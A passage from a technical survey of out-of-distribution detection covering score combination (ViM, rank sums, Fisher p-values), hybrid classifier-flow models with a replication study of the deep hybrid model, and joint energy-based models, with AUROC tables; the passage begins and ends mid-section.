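3. Append the virtual logit to the real logits and apply softmax. The probability of the imaginary class is the novelty score.

If training images have an average largest logit of 4 and an average residual of 2, then α = 2. A photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0 and a residual of 2 gets a virtual logit of 4 and a ViM score of 0.48. If its residual were 4, the virtual logit would be 8 and the score 0.98.

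Despite the softmax, ViM is a weighted sum. An increasing function, which leaves the ranking unchanged, converts the score into

α r − log Σ exp(f_k),

the scaled residual plus the energy score. Wang and colleagues estimated the subspace and α from 200,000 training images, without any novel ones. The table compares ViM with its two components for BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and for ViT, a vision transformer that had also trained on a larger collection. ImageNet-O consists of images that its makers selected because they fool detectors, and OpenImage-O is a broad collection that Wang and colleagues filtered by hand.

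| Network and score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, energy | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.636 | 0.785 |
| BiT, residual | 0.806 | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| BiT, ViM | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.839 | 0.909 |
| ViT, energy | 0.971 | 0.934 | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| ViT, residual | 0.927 | 0.922 | 0.986 | 0.882 | 0.929 |
| ViT, ViM | 0.976 | 0.953 | 0.994 | 0.926 | 0.962 |

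ViM beat both components on every collection with both networks, and its average was also higher than either component's on four other networks. Its gain over the better component ranged from 6.8 points for BiT to 1.1 for DeiT, another transformer. However, a score based only on class probabilities beat ViM on iNaturalist with BiT, reaching 0.930. Wang and colleagues suggest that ViM gained less there because iNaturalist images have the smallest average residual of the four collections.

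A poor second score can also do more harm in a linear sum than in SIRC. Xia and Bouganis found that energy alone accepted 14% of the novel colonoscopy frames and ViM accepted 45%, when each accepted 95% of correctly classified known images.

### Rank sums for language models

A model that writes summaries or translations has no single class probability. Its closest equivalent to confidence is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns its own output a high probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a summariser trained on BBC articles that often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity was lower on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC articles, and as a novelty score it had an AUROC of 0.424.

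The generative score is a relative Mahalanobis distance: the distance of a text's internal representation from the training text, minus its distance from broad web text, which stands in for novel inputs. If both densities are Gaussian, this difference equals twice the log of the ratio of the web-text density to the training-text density, plus a constant. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the score reached 0.958 when applied to the model's output.

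To combine the two, Ren and colleagues rank N inputs by each score, convert the ranks to percentiles and add them:

100 · R_perplexity(x)/N + 100 · R_distance(x)/N.

Ranks put the two scores on the same scale, since a perplexity of 20 and a distance of 500 both become numbers between 0 and 100. The aim was to predict output quality as well as detect novelty. The table shows Kendall's tau between each score and quality. Tau is a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. People rated the summaries, and an automatic measure rated the translations.

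| Test | Perplexity | Relative distance | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, BBC articles only | 0.256 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| Summaries, BBC and novel sources | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.415 |
| Translations, familiar and novel sources | 0.286 | 0.195 | 0.361 |

The sum outperformed both components when the test included novel sources but did not improve on them for familiar articles. This agrees with the decision theory, because a bad output may result from either a difficult familiar text or a novel one. The result is not evidence that perplexity improves pure novelty detection. Perplexity had an AUROC below 0.5 on some news articles, so adding it could easily make novelty detection worse.

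A linear regression that learned its weights from quality scores on a tenth of the data reached 0.422 on the mixed summaries, only slightly above the rank sum, which has no learned weights and reached 0.415. But the rank sum depends on which inputs are ranked together. If an operator ranks each day's inputs against one another, the same article gets a lower novelty percentile on a day with many strange inputs. Ranking against a fixed set of in-distribution inputs avoids this.

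### Combined p-values

A score's percentile among held-out in-distribution inputs can be converted to a p-value, the share of those inputs that score at least as high. If 10 of 1,000 held-out photographs have Mahalanobis scores at least as high as the test photograph's, the p-value is 0.01. P-values also put different scores on a common scale, which is why *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) converts scores to p-values before combining them.

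Fisher's method combines k such p-values into

−2 (ln p_1 + … + ln p_k).

If the scores are independent, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom on in-distribution inputs. With two scores, a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of 9.49. A photograph with two p-values of 0.08 scores 10.1, so the detector flags it even though neither p-value is below 0.05. A photograph with p-values of 0.4 and 0.001 scores 15.6, mostly because of the smaller value.

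The calibration is no longer accurate when the scores are correlated. If two scores always give the same p-value p, the statistic is −4 ln p, which exceeds the threshold of 9.49 whenever p is below 0.093, so the detector flags 9.3% of in-distribution inputs instead of 5%. Dadalto and colleagues use Brown's correction, which fits a rescaled chi-squared distribution to the statistic's mean and variance. In this example, it raises the threshold to 11.98 and restores the 5% rate exactly. The correction does not change how inputs are ranked, so AUROC stays the same.

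Combining the 14 detectors with Fisher's method gave an average AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.893 for averaging their standardised scores. Most of the gain over the best individual detector (0.884) therefore comes from averaging many detectors, not from the p-values. Fisher's method beat all the individual detectors on four of the eight novel collections. Its main benefit was consistency, since it ranked among the top four methods on every collection, while the best individual detectors varied between collections.

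P-values lose information at the extremes. If an aeroplane and a page of text both score higher than all 1,000 held-out photographs, they get the same p-value, even if one scores much higher than the other. The estimated p-value is also zero, which has no logarithm. Conformal p-values avoid the zero by counting the test input among the held-out ones, so the smallest possible value is 1/1,001.

The same methods can combine several scores from one model. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) combines two statistics of a generative model and reports that the resulting detector is more robust than one using either statistic alone.

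### One threshold or two

Many practical systems give each score its own threshold instead of adding the scores. Some flag an input if either score exceeds its threshold, and others only if both do. The table compares these rules for the two independent normal scores of AUROC 0.856, with thresholds that keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Rule | False-alarm rate of each test | Novel inputs detected |
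|---|---|---|
| One score alone | 5% | 44% |
| Flag if either fires | 2.5% | 54% |
| Flag if both fire | 22.4% | 59% |
| One threshold on the sum | no separate tests | 68% |

If the operator leaves each threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate and flags an input whenever either score crosses its threshold, detection rises to 69%, but the overall false-alarm rate nearly doubles to 9.75%. Summing the two scores would give 80% detection at that same false-alarm rate.

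Summing the scores suits novel inputs that are somewhat unusual on both, but separate thresholds suit those that are extreme on only one. Suppose each novel input stands out by four standard deviations on one score and looks ordinary on the other. At a 5% false-alarm rate, flagging an input when either score crosses its threshold detects 98% of the novel inputs. The sum detects only 88%, because the ordinary score adds random variation without helping to separate novel inputs from familiar ones.

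Siwek and colleagues measured rates for two separate tests on the electronic nose. One test used the Mahalanobis score of the network's features. The other used a second, small network trained to separate real sensor readings from artificial ones, which they made by mixing the averages of two known classes or by moving readings away from their class average. They set each test's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on held-out known samples. Neither test uses a classifier's confidence, but the arithmetic for combining two tests is the same for any pair.

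| Rule | False alarms | Novel samples detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score alone | 5.2% | 87.3% |
| Second network alone | 5.2% | 67.5% |
| Flag if both fire | 0.8% | 66.8% |
| Flag if either fires | 9.6% | 88.0% |

The last row follows from the others because the share flagged by either test is the sum of the two shares minus the share flagged by both. Adding the second network this way would catch only 0.7% more of the novel samples and raise false alarms by 4.4 points. The Mahalanobis score already caught nearly everything the second network caught, but the two mostly raised false alarms on different samples. If their detections had been independent, flagging a sample when either test fires would have caught 96% of the novel samples.

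This pattern favours requiring both tests to flag a sample, which cut false alarms to less than a sixth but also lost a fifth of the novel samples. A stricter threshold on the Mahalanobis score would also reduce false alarms, so the second network is worthwhile only if the Mahalanobis score alone detects less than 66.8% of novel samples at a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

The choice of score did not carry over to other data. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.971 on the acorns to 0.628 on a public set of gas measurements in which the sensors drifted over three years. Averaging the probabilities of the network and the support vector machine gave 0.768 on the gases, better than either alone (0.680 and 0.715), but on the acorns the average was slightly worse than the support vector machine. With only five pathogens and six gases, none of the differences that Siwek and colleagues tested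 was statistically significant.

In a larger comparison, Dadalto and colleagues combined p-values from 14 detectors. Using the smallest p-value amounts to flagging an input if any detector flags it, and using the largest amounts to requiring all of them to flag it. The average AUROC was 0.898 for Fisher's method, 0.885 for the smallest p-value and 0.865 for the largest. On Textures, however, the smallest p-value did better than Fisher's method, at 0.972 against 0.964.

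Statistical corrections can keep the either-fires rule from adding false alarms. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, so a 5% limit gives two tests 2.5% each, and it works however the scores are correlated. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. With two tests, it flags an input if one p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) builds a detector on this procedure with conformal p-values. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) applies it to detectors based on several networks and reports accepting close to the target share of in-distribution inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes that the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, which scores from one network may not satisfy.

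### Tuning the weights on known outliers

A designer who has some novel inputs can choose the weights that best detect them. Lee and colleagues set their layer weights this way, with logistic regression. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) describes the procedure and notes that it may be difficult to know in advance which novel inputs a system will receive.

As an example of how combining scores can go wrong, suppose feature density and confidence are independent, normally distributed scores. Textures stand out by 3 standard deviations on density but only 0.5 on confidence, while foxes stand out by 0.5 on density and 1.5 on confidence.

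| Weights, density to confidence | AUROC on textures | AUROC on foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.983 | 0.638 |
| 6 to 1, best for textures | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.960 | 0.841 |
| 1 to 3, best for foxes | 0.843 | 0.868 |
| Confidence alone | 0.638 | 0.856 |

Tuning the weights on textures gives a ratio of 6 to 1 and an AUROC of 0.984. On foxes, however, the tuned hybrid does far worse than confidence alone. Equal weights would have scored 2.4 points lower than the tuned weights on textures but 14 points higher on foxes.

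Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they multiplied ViM's α by various factors. They report that tuning the weight easily improved results on some kinds of novel data but rarely on all of them at once, and that the value set from training data was best overall. They give the two parts equal importance because the novel data are unknown. Equal importance is still an assumption, as the sum of a strong and a weak score shows, but it does not depend on one collection of outliers.

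Choosing which scores to include carries the same risk as choosing their weights. Dadalto and colleagues searched all subsets of their 14 detectors, using the test data to compare them. The best four for SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, were MSP, GradNorm, ReAct and a relative Mahalanobis score. This combination reached an AUROC of 0.797, about 5% better than all 14 together. The best four for SSB-Easy, whose classes are the most distant from ImageNet's, were DICE, MaxCos, KL Matching and ViM, none of which were among the best four for SSB-Hard.

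## Training a classifier and a density model together

When a classifier and a density model train together, the class labels also shape what the density model learns, and the density loss shapes the classifier's features. Combining the two models' scores after training, by contrast, changes neither model.

### Four designs

In their 2019 hybrid, Nalisnick and colleagues put a linear classifier on top of a flow over pixels and weighted the density term in the loss by λ. They found that the model works better with a reduced λ. The flow's volume term increases when the flow stretches the space around the training images, so training pushes the flow to turn small changes in an image into large changes in its output z. A lower λ weakens this push. If an image's density falls below the threshold, the system replaces the classifier's probabilities with equal ones for every class. The model can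 also train on unlabeled images, using only the density term.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, suspect that the output of an invertible network is a poor basis for classification. Their design, OpenHybrid, starts with an ordinary network, the encoder, which turns an image into 512 features h. The classifier and the flow both take h as input. For each training image, the loss is

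−log p(y|h) − λ log p(h) / (512 ln 2),

with λ = 1. The division expresses the flow's loss in bits per feature. At test time, OpenHybrid rejects an image on its feature density alone, however confident the classifier is. The classifier then labels the images that remain.

In *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao and Zhang keep this layout but use a larger encoder with 640 features and update all the weights at once. They add spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. At test time, they score inputs by either the density alone or the density multiplied by the classifier confidence, though the density usually dominates the product.

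In *HYBOOD*, Lee, Ahn and Choe (2025) use the 2019 layout again, with a Glow flow on pixels. They average the flow's output over image positions before passing it to a linear classifier, which reduces the classifier's parameters from 15,360 to 240. The loss is again a weighted sum, with λ = 0.75 for handwritten digits and 0.30 for CIFAR-10.

| Design | Input to the flow | Input to the classifier | Novelty score |
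|---|---|---|---|
| Flow hybrid (2019) | image | flow output | −log p(x) |
| OpenHybrid | encoder features | encoder features | −log p(h) |
| Deep hybrid model | encoder features | encoder features | −log p(h) or −log (p(h) · max p_k) |
| HYBOOD | image | averaged flow output | −log p(x) |

Only the deep hybrid model has a score that includes classifier confidence, so results from the other three cannot show whether combining confidence with density improves novelty detection over density alone.

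HYBOOD shows how much classification performance can suffer when a classifier is built on a flow. It reached an F1 score of 0.678 on CIFAR-10, while the classifier in the deep hybrid model labels 96% of the same test images correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not accuracy, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the difference in measures. Histograms of HYBOOD's log density show clothing well separated from handwritten digits, and house numbers partly separated from CIFAR-10. Digits corrupted by fog, stripes or impulse noise lay even further from ordinary digits than the clothing did, so an operator could not use a threshold on this score to accept a foggy "7" and reject a shoe.

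### What OpenHybrid achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenHybrid by randomly splitting the ten classes of a data set into six known and four unknown, and averaged AUROC over five splits. For TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they used 20 known classes and treated the rest as unknown. The figures for the 2019 flow hybrid come from their own reimplementation.

| Score | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
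|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.577 |
| Flow hybrid (2019) | 0.643 | 0.559 | 0.583 | 0.520 |
| OpenHybrid | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.793 |

The best of the other methods compared on CIFAR-10 uses an autoencoder and scored 0.895. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes treated as known, OpenHybrid scored 0.951 against CIFAR-100 and 0.998 against SVHN, so the reversal seen in flows trained on pixels had disappeared. However, the 0.677 for classifier confidence is a low baseline, and later work raised it much higher by training the classifier better.

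To test whether joint training caused the improvement, they also trained the encoder and classifier first, froze them, and then fitted the flow. Joint training gave higher F-scores on all three data sets: 0.865 against 0.791 on CIFAR-10, 0.912 against 0.842 on SVHN and 0.942 against 0.847 on MNIST. An F-score depends on the rejection threshold, which they set for both versions at 80 units above the lowest log density in the training set. Flows fitted to different features can produce log densities on different scales, so the same margin may suit one version and not the other. AUROC would have been a fairer comparison because it needs no threshold.

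Part of the improvement came just from modelling features. On MNIST, even the version with the frozen encoder separated known from unknown digits better than the 2019 hybrid did.

### A claim of perfect detection

Cao and Zhang think OpenHybrid uses the wrong density. Its flow measures p(h), the density of the features, whereas they want p(x), the density of the images. The two differ by how much the encoder stretches or shrinks the space around x, which takes a lot of computation to find when the network isn't invertible. They therefore build an encoder that changes volumes so little that p(h) ≈ p(x).

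The encoder is a residual network, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor β, with β below 1, the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − β and 1 + β. It therefore keeps different inputs distinct and limits how far apart it moves them. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g by scaling down any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by more than a factor c.

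The table shows AUROC, averaged over ten training runs, for a plain classifier's confidence, the joint model without spectral normalisation, and the full deep hybrid model.

| In-distribution / novel | Plain classifier | Without spectral normalisation | Deep hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.923 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.862 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
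| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.806 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

The full model also scored 1.000 at recognising queries that a text-based assistant had not learned to handle. Without spectral normalisation, some runs scored 100% and others below 90%. Cao and Zhang take this as evidence that preserving the density makes the detector stable.

Their theory requires a cap below 1 on each layer's stretch, but they set c = 6 for images, so the theory does not cover the image models that produced these results. They say a looser cap is needed in practice because the usual quick estimate of a layer's stretch is much too high for convolutional layers. Even if that is right, nothing guarantees that p(h) is close to p(x) with the looser cap. They also did not release their code.

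### The replication

In the master's thesis *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models*, Schlumbom (2024) rebuilt the model from its description. The description left out several details, including which layer's features go to the flow and how to train each part, so Schlumbom searched through the plausible options. Schlumbom and Frank (2025) later published the work as a journal article, *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

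Stochastic gradient descent suited the encoder and classifier, but the flow needed Adam. OpenHybrid's flow begins with a logit transform, which is meant for inputs in a fixed range, and adding it lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.906 to 0.754. Dividing each feature vector by its largest absolute entry helped most, and detection failed completely without any such normalisation.

The cap c mattered less than the original results suggest. Values of 2.5 or 3 worked well and detection got worse at 2 and below, but removing spectral normalisation did not produce the instability that Cao and Zhang describe.

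With Cao and Zhang's λ of 0.06, accuracy fell and AUROC was about 0.5. Schlumbom settled on 0.000375 for CIFAR-10, which is 160 times smaller. Some of this difference may come from units, because OpenHybrid's loss is in bits per feature, whereas Schlumbom's formula uses the total log density in nats. Cao and Zhang took most of the flow's settings from OpenHybrid. If they also used its units, their 0.06 would be about 0.00014 on Schlumbom's scale. The failure at 0.06 is therefore weak evidence against the original model.

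The next table gives the replication's AUROC for feature density and for classifier confidence, both from the same jointly trained network.

| In-distribution | Novel | Feature density | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.974 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.707 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.623 | 0.801 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
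| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Stink bugs | two other species | 0.603 | 0.760 |
| Stink bugs | SVHN | 0.904 | 0.829 |

When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, density beat confidence by 4 points against CIFAR-100 and 3 against SVHN. However, Schlumbom chose the settings largely by their AUROC on CIFAR-100, so the search had already used the novel data. Even with that advantage, the model's AUROC was far below 1.000. When the model was trained on CIFAR-100, density did much worse than confidence. Schlumbom suspects that the flow had trouble modelling a hundred clusters of features with few examples each.

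Schlumbom scored images by density alone, so the replication does not test the product of density and confidence. Confidence might have had some influence on the product, because the middle half of the CIFAR-10 test images spanned only 3.7 nats of log density, and with ten classes the log of the confidence can vary by up to 2.3 nats.

### Images that no detector could separate

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are supposed to have no classes in common, but some of their images overlap. Schlumbom cites Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, who found a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer" and a tractor labelled "truck" in the CIFAR-10 test set. Fox, kangaroo and tractor are all CIFAR-100 classes. The makers of CIFAR-10 deliberately left out pickup trucks because CIFAR-100 has a class for them, but a few are in the dataset anyway. One photograph of a van appears in both test sets, labelled "car" in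 one and "bus" in the other, and any detector that depends only on the image must give both copies the same score.

This rules out a literal 100%. It does not by itself rule out the published figure, because an AUROC that rounds to 1.000 can still have up to 0.05% of pairs in the wrong order. That would be the result of ranking five of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 image. The published figure is therefore in doubt if more than a handful of images are truly ambiguous. In the five closest pairs of features in the replication, the CIFAR-10 images were all cars or trucks and the CIFAR-100 images were all buses or pickups. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images of each of those two classes, so more than a handful could be ambiguous. Schlumbom and Frank conclude that perfect detection is impossible on this benchmark. The overlap, the failure to reproduce the result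 and the lack of code are together good reason to set the 100% aside.

### The stink bugs

New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries wants to keep out the brown marmorated stink bug, an agricultural pest that resembles several species already in the country. To test novelty detection on this problem, Schlumbom trained the classifier on iNaturalist photographs of four of the resident species and used images of the marmorated bug and another foreign species as the novel examples. One resident species accounted for three quarters of the known photographs, so Schlumbom capped each species at 5,000.

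The classifier correctly labelled 81% of the bugs from species it was trained on. Feature density separated these from unfamiliar species with an AUROC of only 0.603, compared with 0.760 for the same network's confidence. However, density was better than confidence at detecting images of house numbers as novel. Similarly, normalizing flows fitted to frozen features work best on inputs that differ greatly from the training data.

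Schlumbom suggests that the foreign bugs share most of the features the classifier learned for telling the resident bugs apart. Shrinking the photographs to 32 or 64 pixels on the shorter side must also have hidden some of the markings an entomologist would use. But the classifier's confidence scores came from the same small images, so the flow could have done better.

### Feature collapse

In joint training on features, the encoder can change the features to make their density higher. This weakness does not arise when a flow models pixels, because the pixels are fixed.

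Suppose the encoder multiplies all 512 features by 0.9. The region that the training features occupy then shrinks to 0.9^512 of its former volume and holds the same total probability, so the density rises by the inverse of that factor. The log density of every image increases by

512 × ln(1/0.9) = 53.9 nats.

Once the flow has adjusted to the smaller features, it increases the log-density of novel images by the same amount. The ranking of images and the AUROC therefore stay the same, even though the loss has fallen by 54λ.

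Halving the feature values instead raises the log density by 355 nats. The log density grows without limit as the features approach a single point, but the classification loss cannot fall below zero and is soon close to it. On CIFAR-10 test images, Cao and Zhang's classifier had an average loss of 0.149 nats. The table compares this with the reduction in total loss from shrinking 640 features by 10%, which raises the log density by 67.4 nats.

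| λ, applied to total log density | Reduction in loss from 10% shrinkage | Multiple of the classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 4.0 | 27 |
| 0.0036 | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 0.000375 | 0.025 | 0.17 |

At first, the shrinkage need not harm the classifier, which can multiply its weights by 1/0.9 and produce the same logits. But the density loss also rewards the encoder for removing differences between images, including those that separate cats from dogs, which the classification loss rewards it for keeping. Schlumbom calls the relationship between the two parts adversarial, and λ determines which has more influence on the encoder. Differences that would reveal a novel image are even less protected, because neither loss directly rewards the encoder for keeping them.

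The 2019 hybrid and HYBOOD avoid the problem because their densities include the volume term for the whole mapping from pixels to z. If such a flow multiplied 3,072 standard normal coordinates by 0.9, a typical image would gain 292 nats of log-density from lying closer to the centre but lose 324 nats from the volume term. OpenHybrid and the deep hybrid model include the volume term for the flow but not for the encoder, so their densities do not penalise shrinkage in the encoder.

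Schlumbom found that the change from a working detector to a useless one is abrupt. In short training runs on CIFAR-10, increasing λ by 2% was enough to cause it.

| | λ = 0.003594 | λ = 0.003672 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 as novel | 0.745 | 0.500 |
| AUROC, SVHN as novel | 0.946 | 0.549 |
| Flow's log volume term | 0.12 | 1,113 |

The huge volume term means that the flow stretched the features enormously to fill a standard normal distribution, which suggests that the encoder had squeezed them together. The replication divides each vector by its largest entry, which prevents uniform shrinking but doesn't stop the encoder from making all the vectors alike. At λ = 0.1, the features averaged 0.963 with a standard deviation of 0.064, so almost every feature of every image was close to the maximum of 1. Just above the threshold, the standard deviation over all feature values was slightly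 higher than just below it (0.184 against 0.136), so only the volume term indicates the collapse there.

### Keeping the features apart

The simplest remedy is a smaller λ, but it has to be chosen without novel data. Cao and Zhang recommend the largest λ that does not reduce classification accuracy. In the replication, accuracy was a poor guide because it stayed almost constant over a wide range of λ and dropped only well above the threshold. Schlumbom recommends watching the flow's volume term, which needs only in-distribution images. On the stink bugs, this placed the threshold between 0.0025 and 0.005. Below it, the model recognised house numbers much better but still could not recognise the foreign bugs. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the flow failed to learn the features at 0.000375 and the features collapsed above 0.001, so any good value had to lie in the narrow range between.

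Spectral normalisation should also resist collapse, because it stops a block from squashing distances and so from merging different inputs. Schlumbom tested whether it preserves density on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. If p(h) equals p(x), the density should add up to 1 over the whole plane, but the total was about 0.4. Tightening the cap to c = 0.2 raised the total to 0.995 but lowered accuracy from 100% to 91%. On a harder problem with five concentric rings, reducing c from 0.9 to 0.1 cut accuracy from 94% to 20%, the level of random guessing. The assumption behind the deep hybrid model therefore failed even in two dimensions, unless the cap was tight enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy.

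Perfect preservation would probably not be desirable anyway. If p(h) equalled p(x) for every image, the feature density would rank images as the pixel density does, and house numbers would again look more familiar than everyday objects. Cao and Zhang acknowledge that preserving volumes too strictly can harm detection. Feature density improves on pixel density only because the encoder discards some differences and enlarges others, so Cao and Zhang's complaint that OpenHybrid uses p(h) in place of p(x) is hard to accept.

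Schlumbom proposed another remedy after noticing that the flow gave some classes much higher densities than others. It adds a penalty to the loss equal to the gap between the highest and lowest average log density of any class. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced this gap from 3.86 to 0.42 nats. AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.986 on SVHN but fell from 0.906 to 0.879 on CIFAR-100. For the foreign stink bugs, it fell from 0.603 to 0.472, which is worse than guessing. According to Schlumbom, evening out the densities spreads each class over a wider region, which then includes nearby novel images. The penalty also cannot prevent uniform shrinkage, because the gap does not change if every class gains the same 54 nats.

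Freezing the encoder makes collapse impossible. *FlowCon* (Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) trains a flow on the features of an already trained classifier and uses the labels in the flow's loss. Besides the usual density term, a contrastive term pulls the flow's outputs for images of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Each class gets its own normal distribution, and an image is novel if its density is low under all of them. The table shows AUROC for two kinds of classifier.

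| In-distribution / novel | Classifier | Confidence | Energy | FlowCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.729 | 0.743 | 0.670 |

FlowCon clearly outperformed both classifier scores, confidence and energy, with ResNet-18 but did worse than both with WideResNet. Aathreya and Canavan attribute the difference partly to the number of features, which is 512 for ResNet-18 and only 128 for this WideResNet. On six datasets of far novelty, such as house numbers and textures, FlowCon's average was higher than those of both classifier scores with either network.

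λ is still hard to choose when the encoder is frozen. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FlowCon's average AUROC on the far collections was 0.756 at λ = 0.05, 0.836 at 0.07 and 0.758 at 0.3. Aathreya and Canavan used 0.07 throughout. The comparison that favours 0.07 uses the novel test images, and an operator who picked 0.05 would have done slightly worse than the energy score, which reached 0.771 without a flow.

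## Energy scores and detectors trained with outliers

A flow gives an exact density, but combining it with a classifier requires either a second network or a classifier built on invertible layers. An energy-based model avoids both requirements by deriving a density from the classifier's own logits. Designers can't compute this density's normalising constant, so they use training methods that don't require it. Some methods draw sample images from the model, and others use examples of novel inputs.

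### One set of logits, two distributions

Any positive function of an input becomes a density after division by its total over all possible inputs, provided that the total is finite. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, applied this to the exponentials of a classifier's logits f_1, …, f_K. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) takes three lines to derive:

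p(x, y) = exp(f_y) / Z

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k) / Z

p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x) = exp(f_y) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Here Z is the total of the exponentials over all classes and all possible inputs. Summing the joint density over the classes gives p(x). Dividing the joint density by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax probabilities.

Under this model, −log p(x) equals the energy score plus log Z. Since Z is the same for every input, a detector can rank inputs by density without knowing Z. The density depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Of the two photographs compared earlier, the one with logits 4, 1 and 0 has about 20 times the density of the one with logits 1, −2 and −3.

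### Why an ordinary classifier's energy is not a trained density

The three lines apply to any classifier, but ordinary training gives p(x) no reason to match the data. For an image x with label y, ordinary training maximises

log p(y|x) = f_y − log Σ_k exp(f_k),

whereas a model of images and labels together would maximise

log p(x, y) = f_y − log Z.

Ordinary training compares the correct logit only with the other logits of the same photograph, while joint training compares it, through Z, with the logits of every possible photograph. A jointly trained model therefore cannot raise the density of cat photographs without lowering the density of other photographs. Adding 5 to all the logits of every dark photograph would not change an ordinary classifier's loss, but it would multiply the density of those photographs by about 148.

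The earlier snout-length classifier shows how wrong the implied density can be. Its energy score gives an animal with a snout length of 10 about a million times the density of a typical dog with a snout length of 3. If snout length had no upper limit, Z would be infinite and the density would not exist. Pixel values are bounded, so Z is finite for images, but the density can still be inaccurate. When an ordinary classifier's energy score detects novel images, it does so because they tend to produce weaker features, not because the classifier was trained to model density.

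### Training by sampling

JEM adds log p(x) to the usual classification objective. With E(x) for the energy and θ for the network's parameters, the gradient of the added term is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = (average of ∂E(x̂)/∂θ over samples x̂ from the model) − ∂E(x)/∂θ.

Each update therefore lowers the energy of a training image and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. If the model gives some unfamiliar kind of image too much density, samples of that kind appear and training pushes their density down. The loss for one training image x with label y and one sample x̂ is

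−log p(y|x) + E(x) − E(x̂).

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws the samples. It starts from random noise or an earlier sample, changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the energy, adds a little random noise and repeats. Grathwohl and colleagues took 20 such steps per training update. They kept 10,000 earlier samples as starting points and used fresh noise 5% of the time. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so JEM trains many times more slowly than a classifier.

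The samples only roughly follow the model's distribution. In theory the step size determines how much random noise to add, but at useful step sizes that much noise would drown out the gradient, so the sampler used less than a hundredth of that amount. Recently started samples almost always looked like frogs and old ones like cars, a pattern that an accurate sampler would not produce. The hundred generated images with the highest density were all cars. Within each class, the densest images showed a centred object on a white background, similar to the way flows give high densities to simple images.

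Training often diverged. Occasionally, a stored sample had much higher energy than the others and produced a gradient large enough to ruin the network. Limiting the gradients or skipping the unusual samples did not prevent this without harming the results. Grathwohl and colleagues restarted from saved copies of the network, lowered the learning rate, or raised the number of sampling steps to 40.

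### What JEM detects

Energy-based training avoids most of the accuracy loss seen in flow-based classifiers. The energy-based model JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 67.6% for a hybrid based on the flow Glow and 95.8% for a standard classifier of the same design. Removing batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features using the other images in a batch, accounts for most of the gap between JEM and the standard classifier. That change alone lowered the standard classifier's accuracy to 93.6%.

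The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. The gradient score measures how steeply log p(x) changes around an image. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed it because an image can have high density and still be atypical, and they expected the density around such an image to change quickly.

| Score | SVHN | Interpolated CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
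| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
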